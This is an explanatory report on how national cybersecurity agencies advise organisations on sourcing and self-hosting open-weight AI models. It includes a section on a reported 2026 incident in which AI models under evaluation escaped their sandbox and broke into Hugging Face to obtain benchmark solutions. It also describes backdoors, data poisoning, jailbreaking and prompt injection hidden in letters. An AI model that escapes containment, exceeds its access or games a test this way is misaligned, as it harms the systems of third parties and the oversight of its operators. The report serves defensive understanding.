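# Cybersecurity agencies' guidance on sourcing and running open-weight AI models

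## The agencies, their publications and the basic terms

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, whether or not the training data and code come with them. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Markovic explains in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) that a closed model stays with the company that built it and that customers usually reach it through an online service. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines and alter it, but may also have to do security work that a provider would otherwise do.

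Since 2023 the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada have published, separately and jointly, a good deal of advice relevant to sourcing and running open-weight models. They wrote most of it for AI systems in general, so an organisation with a downloaded model has to pick out the parts that apply. It also needs to know which agencies issued each text and whether anyone is obliged to follow it.

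In an invented example, a public authority with 2,000 staff wants an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters to summarise confidential case files. Parameters are the weights plus a smaller set of constants, called biases. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), a guide from the French agency ANSSI, defines a weight as a coefficient, adjusted during training, on the connection between two neurons, and a bias as a constant linked to a neuron. ANSSI uses "model" to mean the neural network together with these parameters.

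### From the developer to the server

A developer trains a language model by running large amounts of text through a neural network and adjusting the network's weights until it predicts the text well. To share the model, the developer has to serialise it, which means saving it as a file that others can store and load. The authority's model takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common format, and 15 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, which is also common.

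The developer uploads the files to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. Other people then change the model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task), merge it with another model, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and they may upload the result under a new name. In joint guidance summarised by Markovic, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that such changes can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. A search on the hub may therefore return the original alongside modified versions that perform just as well in a demonstration. To tell them apart, the authority needs their provenance, the documented record of who made a model or dataset, from what, and how it has changed since. An AI bill of materials, a structured list of a system's models, datasets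 and software components and their origins, is one way to record this.

The authority's technicians download the model files, preferably into a quarantine environment, an isolated system where they can inspect a model before admitting it to the authority's network. If they are satisfied, they copy the model to a machine with graphics processors and start an inference server, the software that loads the model and answers requests. Caseworkers' requests and the model's answers then travel over the authority's own network. This is called self-hosting, which means running a model on infrastructure the organisation controls, either on its premises or in a private cloud.

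When a caseworker pastes a case file into a hosted chatbot, the text goes to the provider's machines, where the model's weights stay. This is third-party hosting, the use of a model that another company runs, through an app or a programming interface. The provider can filter requests, watch for abuse and replace the model overnight, and its customers may never notice. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring of this kind, according to Markovic, while developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files.

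*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that people can get round its safeguards by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the safeguards fail. Because a released model can't be recalled, no supplier can switch off one that 2,000 people have come to rely on. But if the developer finds a serious flaw, the copy on the authority's server won't be replaced by a supplier.

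Whether a model is open is a separate question from who hosts it. A cloud company may run an open-weight model for its customers, and a vendor may install a closed model on a customer's premises. ANSSI describes several ways an organisation and its suppliers can share responsibility, and asks the organisation to assess the risks of the arrangement it chooses. The authority plans to run a publicly available model on its own machines, which makes it responsible for nearly everything except the original training.

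It cannot inspect that training, which can introduce two hazards. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor can perform normally on everything else, so a few weeks of good summaries would be little evidence that it has none.

### The five agencies

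France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, works under the prime minister's office, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) works under the interior ministry. Neither is an intelligence service. The other three agencies belong to organisations that also gather signals intelligence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issues its advice through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, is part of the Communications Security Establishment, according to the centre's *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely*.

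All five agencies protect government systems and advise businesses and the public sector on defending their own. Their different parent organisations mostly affect which agencies publish together. Australia, Canada and the UK belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with New Zealand and the US, and agencies in that partnership wrote several of the joint texts on AI.

On its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the French agency ANSSI distinguishes between the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence and the use of AI by attackers. Advice on running a downloaded model falls under the first category. In its 2024 guide, ANSSI leaves ethics, privacy, intellectual property and personal data to other bodies. An authority with confidential case files will therefore also need guidance from those bodies, above all its data protection regulator.

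### Advice and binding rules

Almost everything these agencies publish on AI is advice. ANSSI offers its recommendations "as is", says it cannot guarantee that they apply directly to any given system, and tells administrators or security managers to validate them first. The English version of ANSSI's text is a courtesy translation, and the French original prevails where the two conflict. In the joint texts of 2023 and February 2025, the agencies disclaim liability in similar terms. A "must" in one of these documents marks a strong recommendation and creates no legal duty.

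An organisation may have a duty under a rule outside the guidance. In the same guide, ANSSI reminds French public administrations that they must apply rule R9 of "Cloud au centre", a government circular on cloud computing. (The guide's own R9 covers a different subject.) For organisations that choose a public cloud and have sensitive data, ANSSI recommends a provider with its SecNumCloud qualification. If the invented authority were French, it would have to follow the circular but not the guide.

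In Australia, by contrast, an authority would meet the agencies' advice more as a list of controls than as a pamphlet. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) maintains the Information Security Manual (ISM), a catalogue of principles and controls that it revises several times a year. The home affairs department runs a protective security framework for government bodies, and in a 2026 advisory under that framework it pointed federal agencies to the manual, as reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the manual's December 2025 edition added AI controls on model and system cards, the integrity of models and training data, rate limits and output filtering. ASD's *ISM March 2026 changes* (2026) records a new principle that makes the board or executive committee accountable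 for secure, controllable and human-supervised AI.

The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, published a voluntary AI cyber security code of practice in January 2025. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains how to meet its provisions, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The government intended the code as the basis for a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which has since issued it as TS 104 223. The standard is not binding by itself, but a buyer can require compliance in a contract.

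Regulators can also give weight to advice that had no legal force. Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that US state, appended a joint guide on deploying AI to its own guidance for law firms and summarised the safeguards it thought most important for firms that run their own tools. If an organisation ignored the agencies' advice and then suffered a breach, these texts would probably be cited against it.

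### The publications and who signed them

The agencies' later guidance builds on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 27 November 2023 with partners from 16 other countries. All five agencies are on the full list of publishing agencies, which appears in the copy on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate (2023).

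Later publications built on the Guidelines. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2024 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is for organisations that use AI and refers developers to the Guidelines. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's notice of the same publication, also titled *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the mitigations apply to both self-hosted and third-party hosted systems. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and six other agencies expanded the Guidelines' chapters on deployment and operation in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, a risk analysis led by the French agency ANSSI for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, also started from the Guidelines.

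The BSI first released its own survey on 15 May 2023, according to Alt, Ibisch and colleagues in *Generative AI Models* (2024). The reading list in the Guidelines gives its older title, *Large Language Models*. The current edition, BSI's *Generative AI Models* (2025), also covers image and video generators. The BSI intends it to raise basic awareness and serve as a foundation for a systematic risk analysis, so it is not a configuration manual.

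The newest of the main texts, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025).

| Publication | Date | Lead | Other signatories | Audience | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development | Nov 2023 | NCSC (UK) and CISA (US) | NSA and FBI (US), ASD, Cyber Centre, ANSSI, BSI, New Zealand, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea | Providers of AI systems, on their own or external models | Advice |
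| Engaging with Artificial Intelligence | Jan 2024 | Australian Signals Directorate | In Canada's notice: Cyber Centre, New Zealand, NCSC (UK), CISA and NSA (US) | Organisations using self-hosted or third-party hosted AI | Advice |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely | Apr 2024 | NSA | CISA and FBI (US), ASD, Cyber Centre, New Zealand, NCSC (UK) | Organisations running externally developed AI on premises or in a private cloud | Advice |
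| Security recommendations for a generative AI system | Apr 2024 | ANSSI | None | Developers, administrators, IT and security managers, users | Advice; refers to a binding circular |
| Generative AI Models | May 2023, revised 2024 and Jan 2025 | BSI | None | Companies and public authorities considering generative AI | Advice |
| AI cyber security code of practice | Jan 2025 | DSIT (UK) | None | Developers and operators of AI systems in particular | Voluntary code |
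| Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach | Feb 2025 | ANSSI | BSI, NCSC (UK), Cyber Centre, Estonia, Finland, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea | Users, operators and developers of AI; policy-makers | Advice |
| AI Data Security | May 2025 | NSA (US) | CISA and FBI (US), ASD, New Zealand, NCSC (UK) | Organisations that train or operate AI systems | Advice |
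| AI and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations | Oct 2025, revised Mar 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate | Since March 2026: Cyber Centre, NCSC (UK), New Zealand, NSA (US), Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Organisations and staff that deploy or develop AI | Advice |

After 2023, different agencies signed different texts. Neither France nor Germany signed the NSA-led deployment guide or the Australian supply chain text, and neither Australia nor the US signed the French risk analysis. The UK's NCSC signed every joint text in the table. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since the later texts overlap heavily and the lists of signatories mostly follow existing partnerships. But a German authority looking for detailed self-hosting advice signed by the BSI will not find it in the April 2024 deployment guide, the text that best fits its situation.

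Canada has several guides. The national catalogue lists the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Artificial intelligence*, from 2023, in an "awareness series", and a companion on generative AI is of the same type. One commenter in *Security baseline for AI*, a thread on the forum of the security professionals' association ISC2, called the companion adequate for awareness but weak for practitioners. The centre's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions* is more practical. It is for organisations of all sizes and sectors, and supplements the centre's existing list of IT security actions. In June 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) pointed organisations to both lists when it warned about the most capable new AI models.

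That warning is typical of the agencies' focus in 2026. In June, the Five Eyes agencies jointly called for action on AI that speeds up attacks, as Uren reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) led two further joint texts. One covers AI agents, systems that plan and act without a person approving every step, and has signatories from all the Five Eyes countries (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*). The other covers AI in cyber defence, and the US did not join it (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence*). In August, ASD (2026) asked boards to consider their reliance on particular AI vendors and the foreign ownership or influence that may come with them.

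Two of the newer texts apply more directly to downloaded models. ANSSI lists a 13 May 2026 publication on software bills of materials for AI among its jointly led international work. That publication came two weeks before a declaration by the G7's cybersecurity working group. According to its news page, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners updated their minimum elements for software bills of materials in general on 30 July.

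### What changed in the Australian text in March 2026

ASD first published its supply chain guidance on 16 October 2025 and replaced it on 5 March 2026. Seven agencies joined the revision as "co-sealers", meaning they put their names to the text. A separate change list, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the revision kept much the same structure and mainly lengthened the explanations.

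Four sections are new. Two are in the general part, one on assessing the integrity of a supply chain and one on revising an organisation's risk management to cover AI. In the risk management section, ASD asks for threat modelling and for an incident response plan specific to the AI supply chain. In the third section, ASD tells organisations to quarantine and test outside data before it enters their internal systems. In the fourth, on performance testing, ASD says organisations should check at the start and periodically afterwards that a model behaves as expected. They should also protect the reference data they use for comparison, since poisoned reference data would make the comparison worthless.

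ASD also improved the explanations of trusted sources, model transparency, input and output monitoring, and security tools. In the current version, ASD says the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify" and that users should judge it for themselves before relying on them.

The quarantine section is the most useful addition for the authority, but ASD placed it under data and, oddly, included no equivalent in the part on models. There, ASD does tell organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it and to treat everything from the web as untrusted. In the older deployment guide, NSA and its partners say to keep imported pre-trained models out of the working network until they have been inspected in a secure development zone. An organisation that reads only the latest publication could miss this instruction.

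### Why the agencies speak of supply chains

None of the publications in the table is about open-weight models, and the term does not appear in four of the main joint texts, which use broader terms. The Guidelines refer to "third-party models or serialised weights", the deployment guide to "externally developed AI systems", and the French-led risk analysis to "pre-trained model providers". The Australian Signals Directorate writes about pre-trained models and third-party components. "Open source" does appear, mainly to describe software and its developers.

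The guide to the UK code comes closest to addressing the subject directly. Sotiropoulos works through four scenarios, including an "open-access LLM", a large language model that anyone may use. In one version, a law firm combines such a model with its confidential casework for legal research, which is close to the invented authority's plan. In another scenario, a software company picks an open-access classification model, trains it further and hosts it to detect fraud. However, Sotiropoulos wrote the guide as a consultant for DSIT to accompany a voluntary code, and its examples are explicitly non-exhaustive.

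Other bodies use the term "open-weight". The Illinois lawyers' regulator, summarising the joint deployment guide, told firms to validate "open-weight models" carefully, so it evidently read the guide's broader wording as covering them. Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance on open-weight models in October 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also discusses them by name in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is concerned that misuse could harm other people, since anyone can remove a model's safeguards after release and run copies that can't be monitored. The cybersecurity agencies' texts on securing AI systems deal mostly with how an outside component could harm the organisation that installs it.

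From a supply-chain perspective, whether a model is open is a secondary question, because a closed model that a vendor delivers on a disk and an open one from a hub both have weights that somebody else trained on data the customer never saw. ANSSI says that using a model trained by a third party may expose an organisation to a supply-chain attack, because an untrusted supplier can train the model to react unexpectedly to a particular query. It suggests auditing the model or keeping it away from critical applications.

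A model's file can be a hazard, as well as its behaviour. The Guidelines tell organisations to treat imported models and weights as untrusted third-party code, since loading them could let an attacker run commands on the machine. Cybersecurity agencies have dealt with that problem in software for decades, and they can extend their existing advice on suppliers, updates and component lists. In the French-led analysis, ANSSI and its partners divide the AI supply chain into computing capacity, models with their software libraries, and data. They note that the players in each may differ considerably in how well they handle security.

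Microsoft and NVIDIA take a similar view. In the passage that Markovic quotes, they write that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk" and point to the model's use and the safeguards around it. The agencies' broad vocabulary seems right here, because a rule for "open-weight models" would miss a closed model stored on disk and cover a harmless classifier from a reputable laboratory.

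The framing fits less well where it assumes a supplier who responds to customers. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to carry out due diligence on vendors, put security requirements into contracts and ensure suppliers report vulnerabilities. The NSA and its partners want the system's primary developer to provide a threat model, an analysis of who might attack it and how. A paying customer can ask for these things, but the authority downloading a model for free has only a licence, which often disclaims all warranties, and perhaps an e-mail address. It may lack even these if the files come from a stranger who compressed somebody else's model.

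When a supplier falls short, the Guidelines call for an organisation to act on its existing risk management policies, and the deployment guide calls for it to make sure it understands and accepts the risk. For the authority, that would mean a named official signing for anything that no upstream supplier will vouch for.

The Guidelines define "provider" to include a public authority that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Providers should secure the system as far as they can and tell their users about the risks that remain. The agencies recognise that a provider who builds on an outside component is also a user of that component, often without the visibility or expertise to assess it. They want the component's maker to take responsibility for security further down the chain. An authority that takes a model from a hub can meet its own duties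 but has little means of making the model's maker do the same.

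## Deciding where the model will run

The five agencies largely agree that confidential material should stay out of public chatbots. They say much less about where it should go instead, and none recommends self-hosting as a general rule. ANSSI and the UK's NCSC permit it. Australia's ASD and its partners address self-hosted and third-party systems together, Germany's BSI raises local operation as a question for buyers, and Canada's Cyber Centre does not include it in its ten AI security actions. An organisation that wants to run a model on its own servers has to build the case from what the agencies write about the risks of self-hosting and of third-party systems.

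### Confidential files and public chatbots

ANSSI compares pasting a file into a public chatbot to putting it on the chatbot provider's storage. Customers can't check how well the service separates their data from other customers' data, so confidentiality depends entirely on trusting the provider. Most services also collect what users type and use it to improve their models. In recommendation R34, ANSSI therefore tells organisations never to include sensitive data in queries to generative AI tools on the Internet, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity.

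The agency's list of sensitive data includes classified and restricted government information, protected research, personal data, a company's contractual, legal and financial data, and IT secrets such as passwords. The authority's case files contain people's names, addresses and circumstances, so R34 covers them even if they aren't marked confidential.

The NCSC had given similar advice in March 2023. *ChatGPT and large language models*, by two of its technical directors, David C and Paul J, explained that chatbots at the time did not learn from a question as soon as someone asked it, so the common fear that they might repeat its contents to the next user was mistaken. But the provider can see the query, stores it, and will almost certainly use it at some point to develop the service. Attackers might steal the stored queries, the provider might publish them by accident, or a company with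 a different attitude to privacy might buy the provider.

David C and Paul J add that a query can be sensitive because of who sends it, as when a chief executive asks how best to lay off an employee. For the authority, a question containing a citizen's name would reveal that it has a file on that person, even if the caseworker included nothing else. The NCSC advises keeping sensitive information out of queries to public models and asking nothing that would cause trouble if it became public. The second part is a good test for staff, who may not know how their organisation classifies a document but can usually tell whether publishing it would cause trouble.

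BSI's advice is milder. In the April 2024 edition of its survey, Alt and colleagues ask users to be cautious with sensitive information but do not forbid sharing it. They warn that inputs may leak on the way to the provider and that the provider may read them or train on them. How likely this is depends on the provider's internal policies, its terms of use and the applicable data protection law. In keeping with this advice, BSI used a language model to help translate the survey into English, explaining that confidentiality was no concern because the German text was already public.

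Australia and New Zealand have given small businesses the same warning. According to CADE's summary, *Australia and New Zealand issue guidance on artificial intelligence and cyber security*, a provider may store or reuse what customers type, depending on its policies.

A business contract can deal with some of this. In its list of ten actions, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends "no train" defaults, which stop a provider from training on a customer's data unless the customer agrees. It also recommends contracts that give customers audit rights, require encryption and access controls for personal information, and set liability for leaks. These clauses reduce the risk of reuse, but the provider still has the data, and a customer can usually discover a breach of contract only after it has happened.

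### ANSSI on trusted hosting

ANSSI advises organisations to match hosting protection to the sensitivity of the data. Under recommendation R11, an organisation should host its AI system in trusted environments that meet the project's confidentiality and integrity needs in all three phases of the system's life: training, deployment and production. ANSSI considers a model as sensitive as the data used to train it. The authority's model comes from a public source, so its weights contain none of the authority's secrets. The authority needs to protect the running service, which processes case files and produces summaries, and any logs of those files or summaries. If the authority later fine-tuned the model on case files, the weights would become as sensitive as the files.

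The phases may take place in different environments. ANSSI gives the example of an organisation that trains a model in a public cloud and then deploys and runs it locally. It permits on-premises hosting without recommending it or presenting it as safer, and it requires appropriate security measures "regardless of the environment chosen".

It is more specific about the cloud. ANSSI defines a public cloud as a hosting service on the Internet that several customers share. For organisations that choose one, recommendation R14 names three cases in which they should take an offer with the SecNumCloud qualification:

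- the system processes sensitive data;
- the system has a critical effect on the organisation's work;
- the organisation does not consider the system's users trustworthy.

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's qualification for cloud providers that meet its security requirements. Version 3.2 of the requirements, from March 2022, includes criteria meant to protect customers' data from non-European laws. The guide on generative AI does not discuss foreign jurisdiction, so a reader who follows R14 gets that protection without learning why it might matter. The authority meets the first of the three conditions and would need a qualified provider if it chose a public cloud. R14 does not help an organisation decide whether to use a public cloud, because it applies only after that decision.

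R14 and R34 appear to conflict, because an organisation can't verify what happens to its data on somebody else's machines, yet R14 allows it to use a qualified cloud provider. This is acceptable partly because a provider must satisfy published requirements to become qualified, and partly because the organisation operates the AI system itself. R34 is for organisations that are only customers of someone else's AI service, whereas under R14 an organisation deploys its own system on rented machines and decides what the system logs, who may use it and when the model changes. An open-weight model suits this arrangement well, because the organisation already has the weights and can load them wherever it likes.

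### How far the other agencies go

Alt and colleagues, writing for the BSI, describe the risk of depending on a model's operator. A customer may have no control over whether the service is available, and often has no say in how the model develops. The operator mostly decides which security mechanisms exist and what the training data look like. An organisation that ran the model itself would avoid the first problem and some of the others, but Alt and colleagues do not make this argument for self-hosting. They mention local operation only in a checklist for choosing a model and an operator, which suggests asking how an organisation can deploy the model and how much computing power and storage it would need on its own premises.

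The general standards recommended in the guidance also lean towards the cloud. They include IT-Grundschutz, BSI's general method for securing IT, along with its C5 criteria catalogue for cloud services and the AIC4 catalogue for AI cloud services. A German authority running a model on its own hardware would rely mainly on IT-Grundschutz.

In the NCSC's post, David C and Paul J distinguish public models from "private" ones, which an organisation either rents from a cloud provider or hosts itself. They write that self-hosted models are likely to be very expensive but, after a security assessment, "may be appropriate for handling organisational data". For models in the cloud, they suggest asking whether the vendor's researchers or partners can see the data, whether the vendor combines it with other customers' data, and under what conditions an employee may read a query.

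The warning about cost is partly out of date. In March 2023 organisations could download few capable models, and the post is mostly about ChatGPT. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model now fits on a single high-end graphics card. The cost of staff to look after it has probably changed much less.

Neither the NCSC post nor the Canadian list covers where data is located. In the NCSC post, David C and Paul J ask who can see the data and in what form, but not which country it is in or whose courts could demand it. They come closest in their remark about a provider changing hands. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security covers encryption, retention limits and audit rights, but not self-hosting. An organisation worried about foreign law will find more help in the SecNumCloud requirements, or in the question ASD put to boards in August 2026 about the foreign ownership of their AI vendors.

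The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends planning for critical infrastructure to operate in isolation for up to three months, which bears indirectly on where to host a model. A hospital or water utility that relied on a model on someone else's servers would lose access to it while isolated, but a model on its own premises would keep working.

Judging by the notice from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* treats self-hosted and third-party systems equally. This is reasonable for a text aimed at every kind of organisation, but it gives little help to a reader choosing between them.

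The agencies have good reasons not to recommend self-hosting to everyone. If they did, many organisations would move data from well-defended providers to unmonitored servers. The first main AI-specific risk listed in *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's notice for the French-led risk analysis, is a compromise of the infrastructure that hosts and manages the AI. An organisation that brings a model in-house becomes responsible for defending that infrastructure. The Centre also warns, in its notice of the joint deployment guide, that state actors in particular may try to take over AI systems to steal sensitive information.

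### What self-hosting changes

The table sorts the main risks by what happens to them when an organisation moves from a third-party service to a model it hosts itself.

| Risk | Effect of self-hosting | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data goes to an AI provider | Removes it | The server must not send logs or usage reports outside |
| The provider keeps queries or trains on them | Removes it | The organisation's own logs now need the same care |
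| A foreign state orders the provider to hand over data | Removes it on the organisation's premises | In a private cloud, the risk depends on who owns the cloud company |
| The provider changes or withdraws the model without notice | Removes it | The organisation has to decide for itself when to replace the model |
| The provider's filters block legitimate work | Removes it | The model may still refuse some requests because of its training |
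| Flaws in the weights, including backdoors, bias and factual errors | Leaves it | The same weights carry the same flaws on any machine |
| Hidden instructions in a document | Leaves it | The model reads instructions and other text in the same way |
| Attackers use known flaws in the software | Adds work | The organisation has to patch the inference server and everything under it |
| Outsiders or unauthorised staff reach the model | Adds work | The organisation has to control access, and an inference server exposed to the Internet is an easy target |
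| Nobody notices an attack | Adds work | The organisation has to monitor the system, at weekends too |

People tend to overlook instructions hidden in the text a model processes. Alt and colleagues explain that a language model doesn't distinguish between an instruction from its user and an imperative sentence in that text. Somebody who writes to the authority could include a line telling the model to describe the application as complete, and the model might do so when it summarises the letter. Running the model on the authority's own server instead of a provider's keeps the file confidential, but it doesn't prevent this or make the summary more accurate.

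The flaws in the weights may even be harder to deal with after the move. A customer of a hosted service can complain to the provider, but models in public repositories pass through many hands. Alt and colleagues note that this can make it difficult to trace a flaw to a particular author.

Patching is likely to take more time than it used to. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations to prepare to patch more often as attackers adopt AI, starting with systems that outsiders can reach. For a self-hosted model, the software to patch includes the inference server, its libraries, the graphics drivers and the operating system.

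Whether self-hosting makes an organisation safer overall depends on how the risk that a provider will misuse, lose or have to surrender the data compares with the risk that the organisation will fail to defend its own server. The agencies do not compare these risks. An authority that already runs a well-defended network with round-the-clock monitoring would only be adding one more system to it. A small council with two IT staff would probably be safer with a qualified provider, even though its data would leave its premises.

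### Self-hosting in government

Governments have started hosting their own models without waiting for a recommendation. In the UK, the Department for Business and Trade runs open models on its internal data platform. Emily Lambert, a data scientist there, explains in the blog post *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (2025) that public AI tools might expose sensitive trade negotiations or personal data from businesses. Teams wanted to sort the articles of free trade agreements by topic, analyse responses to consultations and extract structured data from long documents. Some had already tried open models from Hugging Face, but only on ordinary processors, which were too slow for larger models such as Meta's Llama.

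The department now runs its models on graphics processors through SageMaker, an Amazon service, inside a virtual private cloud, a section of Amazon's cloud closed off from the public Internet and open only to authorised users. Lambert reports that a trial with 15 users drew positive feedback and revealed no critical issues. Cost was one of the biggest challenges, so the department shares the hardware among teams and is experimenting with running larger models on smaller machines.

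The trial shows that a department can set up such a service, but with 15 users it shows little about running one for 2,000. "Self-hosted" here means that the models run under the department's control, but on machines owned by Amazon, an American company. US law allows American authorities to demand data that US companies hold abroad. Amazon's service is a public cloud by ANSSI's definition, and R14 would apply to a French department that did the same with sensitive data.

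In *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025) surveyed the language model projects that the German federal administration had developed for itself, using data from early 2025. Most of the models ran on the administration's own hardware, and most were open models from outside Europe. The projects could switch models with low to moderate effort, or already had several good enough models to choose from. No outside company was essential to running the applications.

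Unlike the British project, the German ones were motivated by digital sovereignty, which Wachsmann and colleagues at the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS define as the state's ability to switch products, shape them and influence suppliers. They found the risks to sovereignty manageable, partly because the systems only assist staff and the administration could carry on if they failed. They were less comfortable with the reliance on foreign models, because developers are changing what they mean by "open source" in AI and future models may come on worse terms. The researchers therefore suggest that Germany consider an open model of its own, built to European norms.

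The study covers only in-house projects, but Wachsmann and colleagues mention evidence that employees also use AI tools their managers have not provided. If the official system is slow and a caseworker pastes data into a chatbot at home instead, self-hosting a model does not protect that data. Project staff also found the legal rules on AI too complicated, and staff on several projects asked for shared cloud infrastructure built for AI, with trained people to run it. Some bodies that host their own models would evidently prefer another part of government to do it.

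### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented argument for having a self-hosted model comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The break-in also shows how much work it takes to defend one's own infrastructure.

The break-in began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks (OpenAI, 2026). The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop such activity. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, worked in an isolated environment. Their only permitted connection was to an internal server from which they could install software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with Internet access, and inferred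 that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the benchmark.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder got into the company's systems through a malicious dataset. The company's software for processing datasets had two weaknesses. One allowed a dataset to bring its own loading code, and the other allowed text in a configuration file to run as code. The intruder used these to run commands on a single machine, then took control of the larger system it belonged to, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

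The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI later confirmed that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models or datasets, and verified that its published software packages were clean. When it disclosed the incident on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

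Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. The responders then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading commercial models over the Internet, but the analysis involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

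So the responders ran GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure instead. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), this was a recently released Chinese open-weight model. It did in hours what would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials referenced in the log left Hugging Face's systems, a second benefit that is closer to the authority's situation. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

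At that point Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it, and it seems OpenAI did not know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the effects of the attack that Hugging Face had just announced. On 19 July OpenAI traced the escape from its own test environment. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that the two incidents were the same. In its account, published on 21 July, OpenAI says that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. That is compatible with the timeline, but the team evidently did not know at first where the activity had led.

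The models' actions do not appear to have been aimed at causing damage. OpenAI describes the models as fixated on solving the test, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical post-mortem as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The responders still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the credentials.

The incident is only partly an argument for self-hosting. The self-hosted model could do the analysis when the commercial models' filters blocked it, and using it kept secrets within the company. But analysing an attack is an unusual task, and filters that block malware commands will seldom block case summaries. Hugging Face also employs many people who know how to run large models, so its success on short notice doesn't mean that a public authority could do the same.

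The events at OpenAI are more worrying for anyone planning an isolated server. OpenAI had cut its test environment off from everything except one service for installing packages, and the models got out through that service. The authority's server will need software updates too, and the route they take will be a gap in its isolation. An ordinary summarising model won't look for the gap, but an outside attacker might come in through it. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. An authority whose IT staff don't work weekends would have had two days less to react.

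### The authority's three options

The authority can rule out a public chatbot because the files contain personal data, and both ANSSI and the NCSC advise against using one for such data. Even if a contract forbade training on the files, the provider would still hold them. The authority can instead run the open-weight model on machines rented from a qualified cloud provider or on its own machines.

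Either way, the model needs the same amount of memory. The server needs 60 gigabytes for the 16-bit (two-byte) weights, or 15 for the 4-bit version, plus memory for the text it is working on. Language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the server stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. A typical model of this size has 64 layers, with 8 pairs of keys and values per layer. Each key or value is made up of 128 16-bit numbers, so each token needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 megabytes. A case file of 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 English words, therefore needs about 5 gigabytes.

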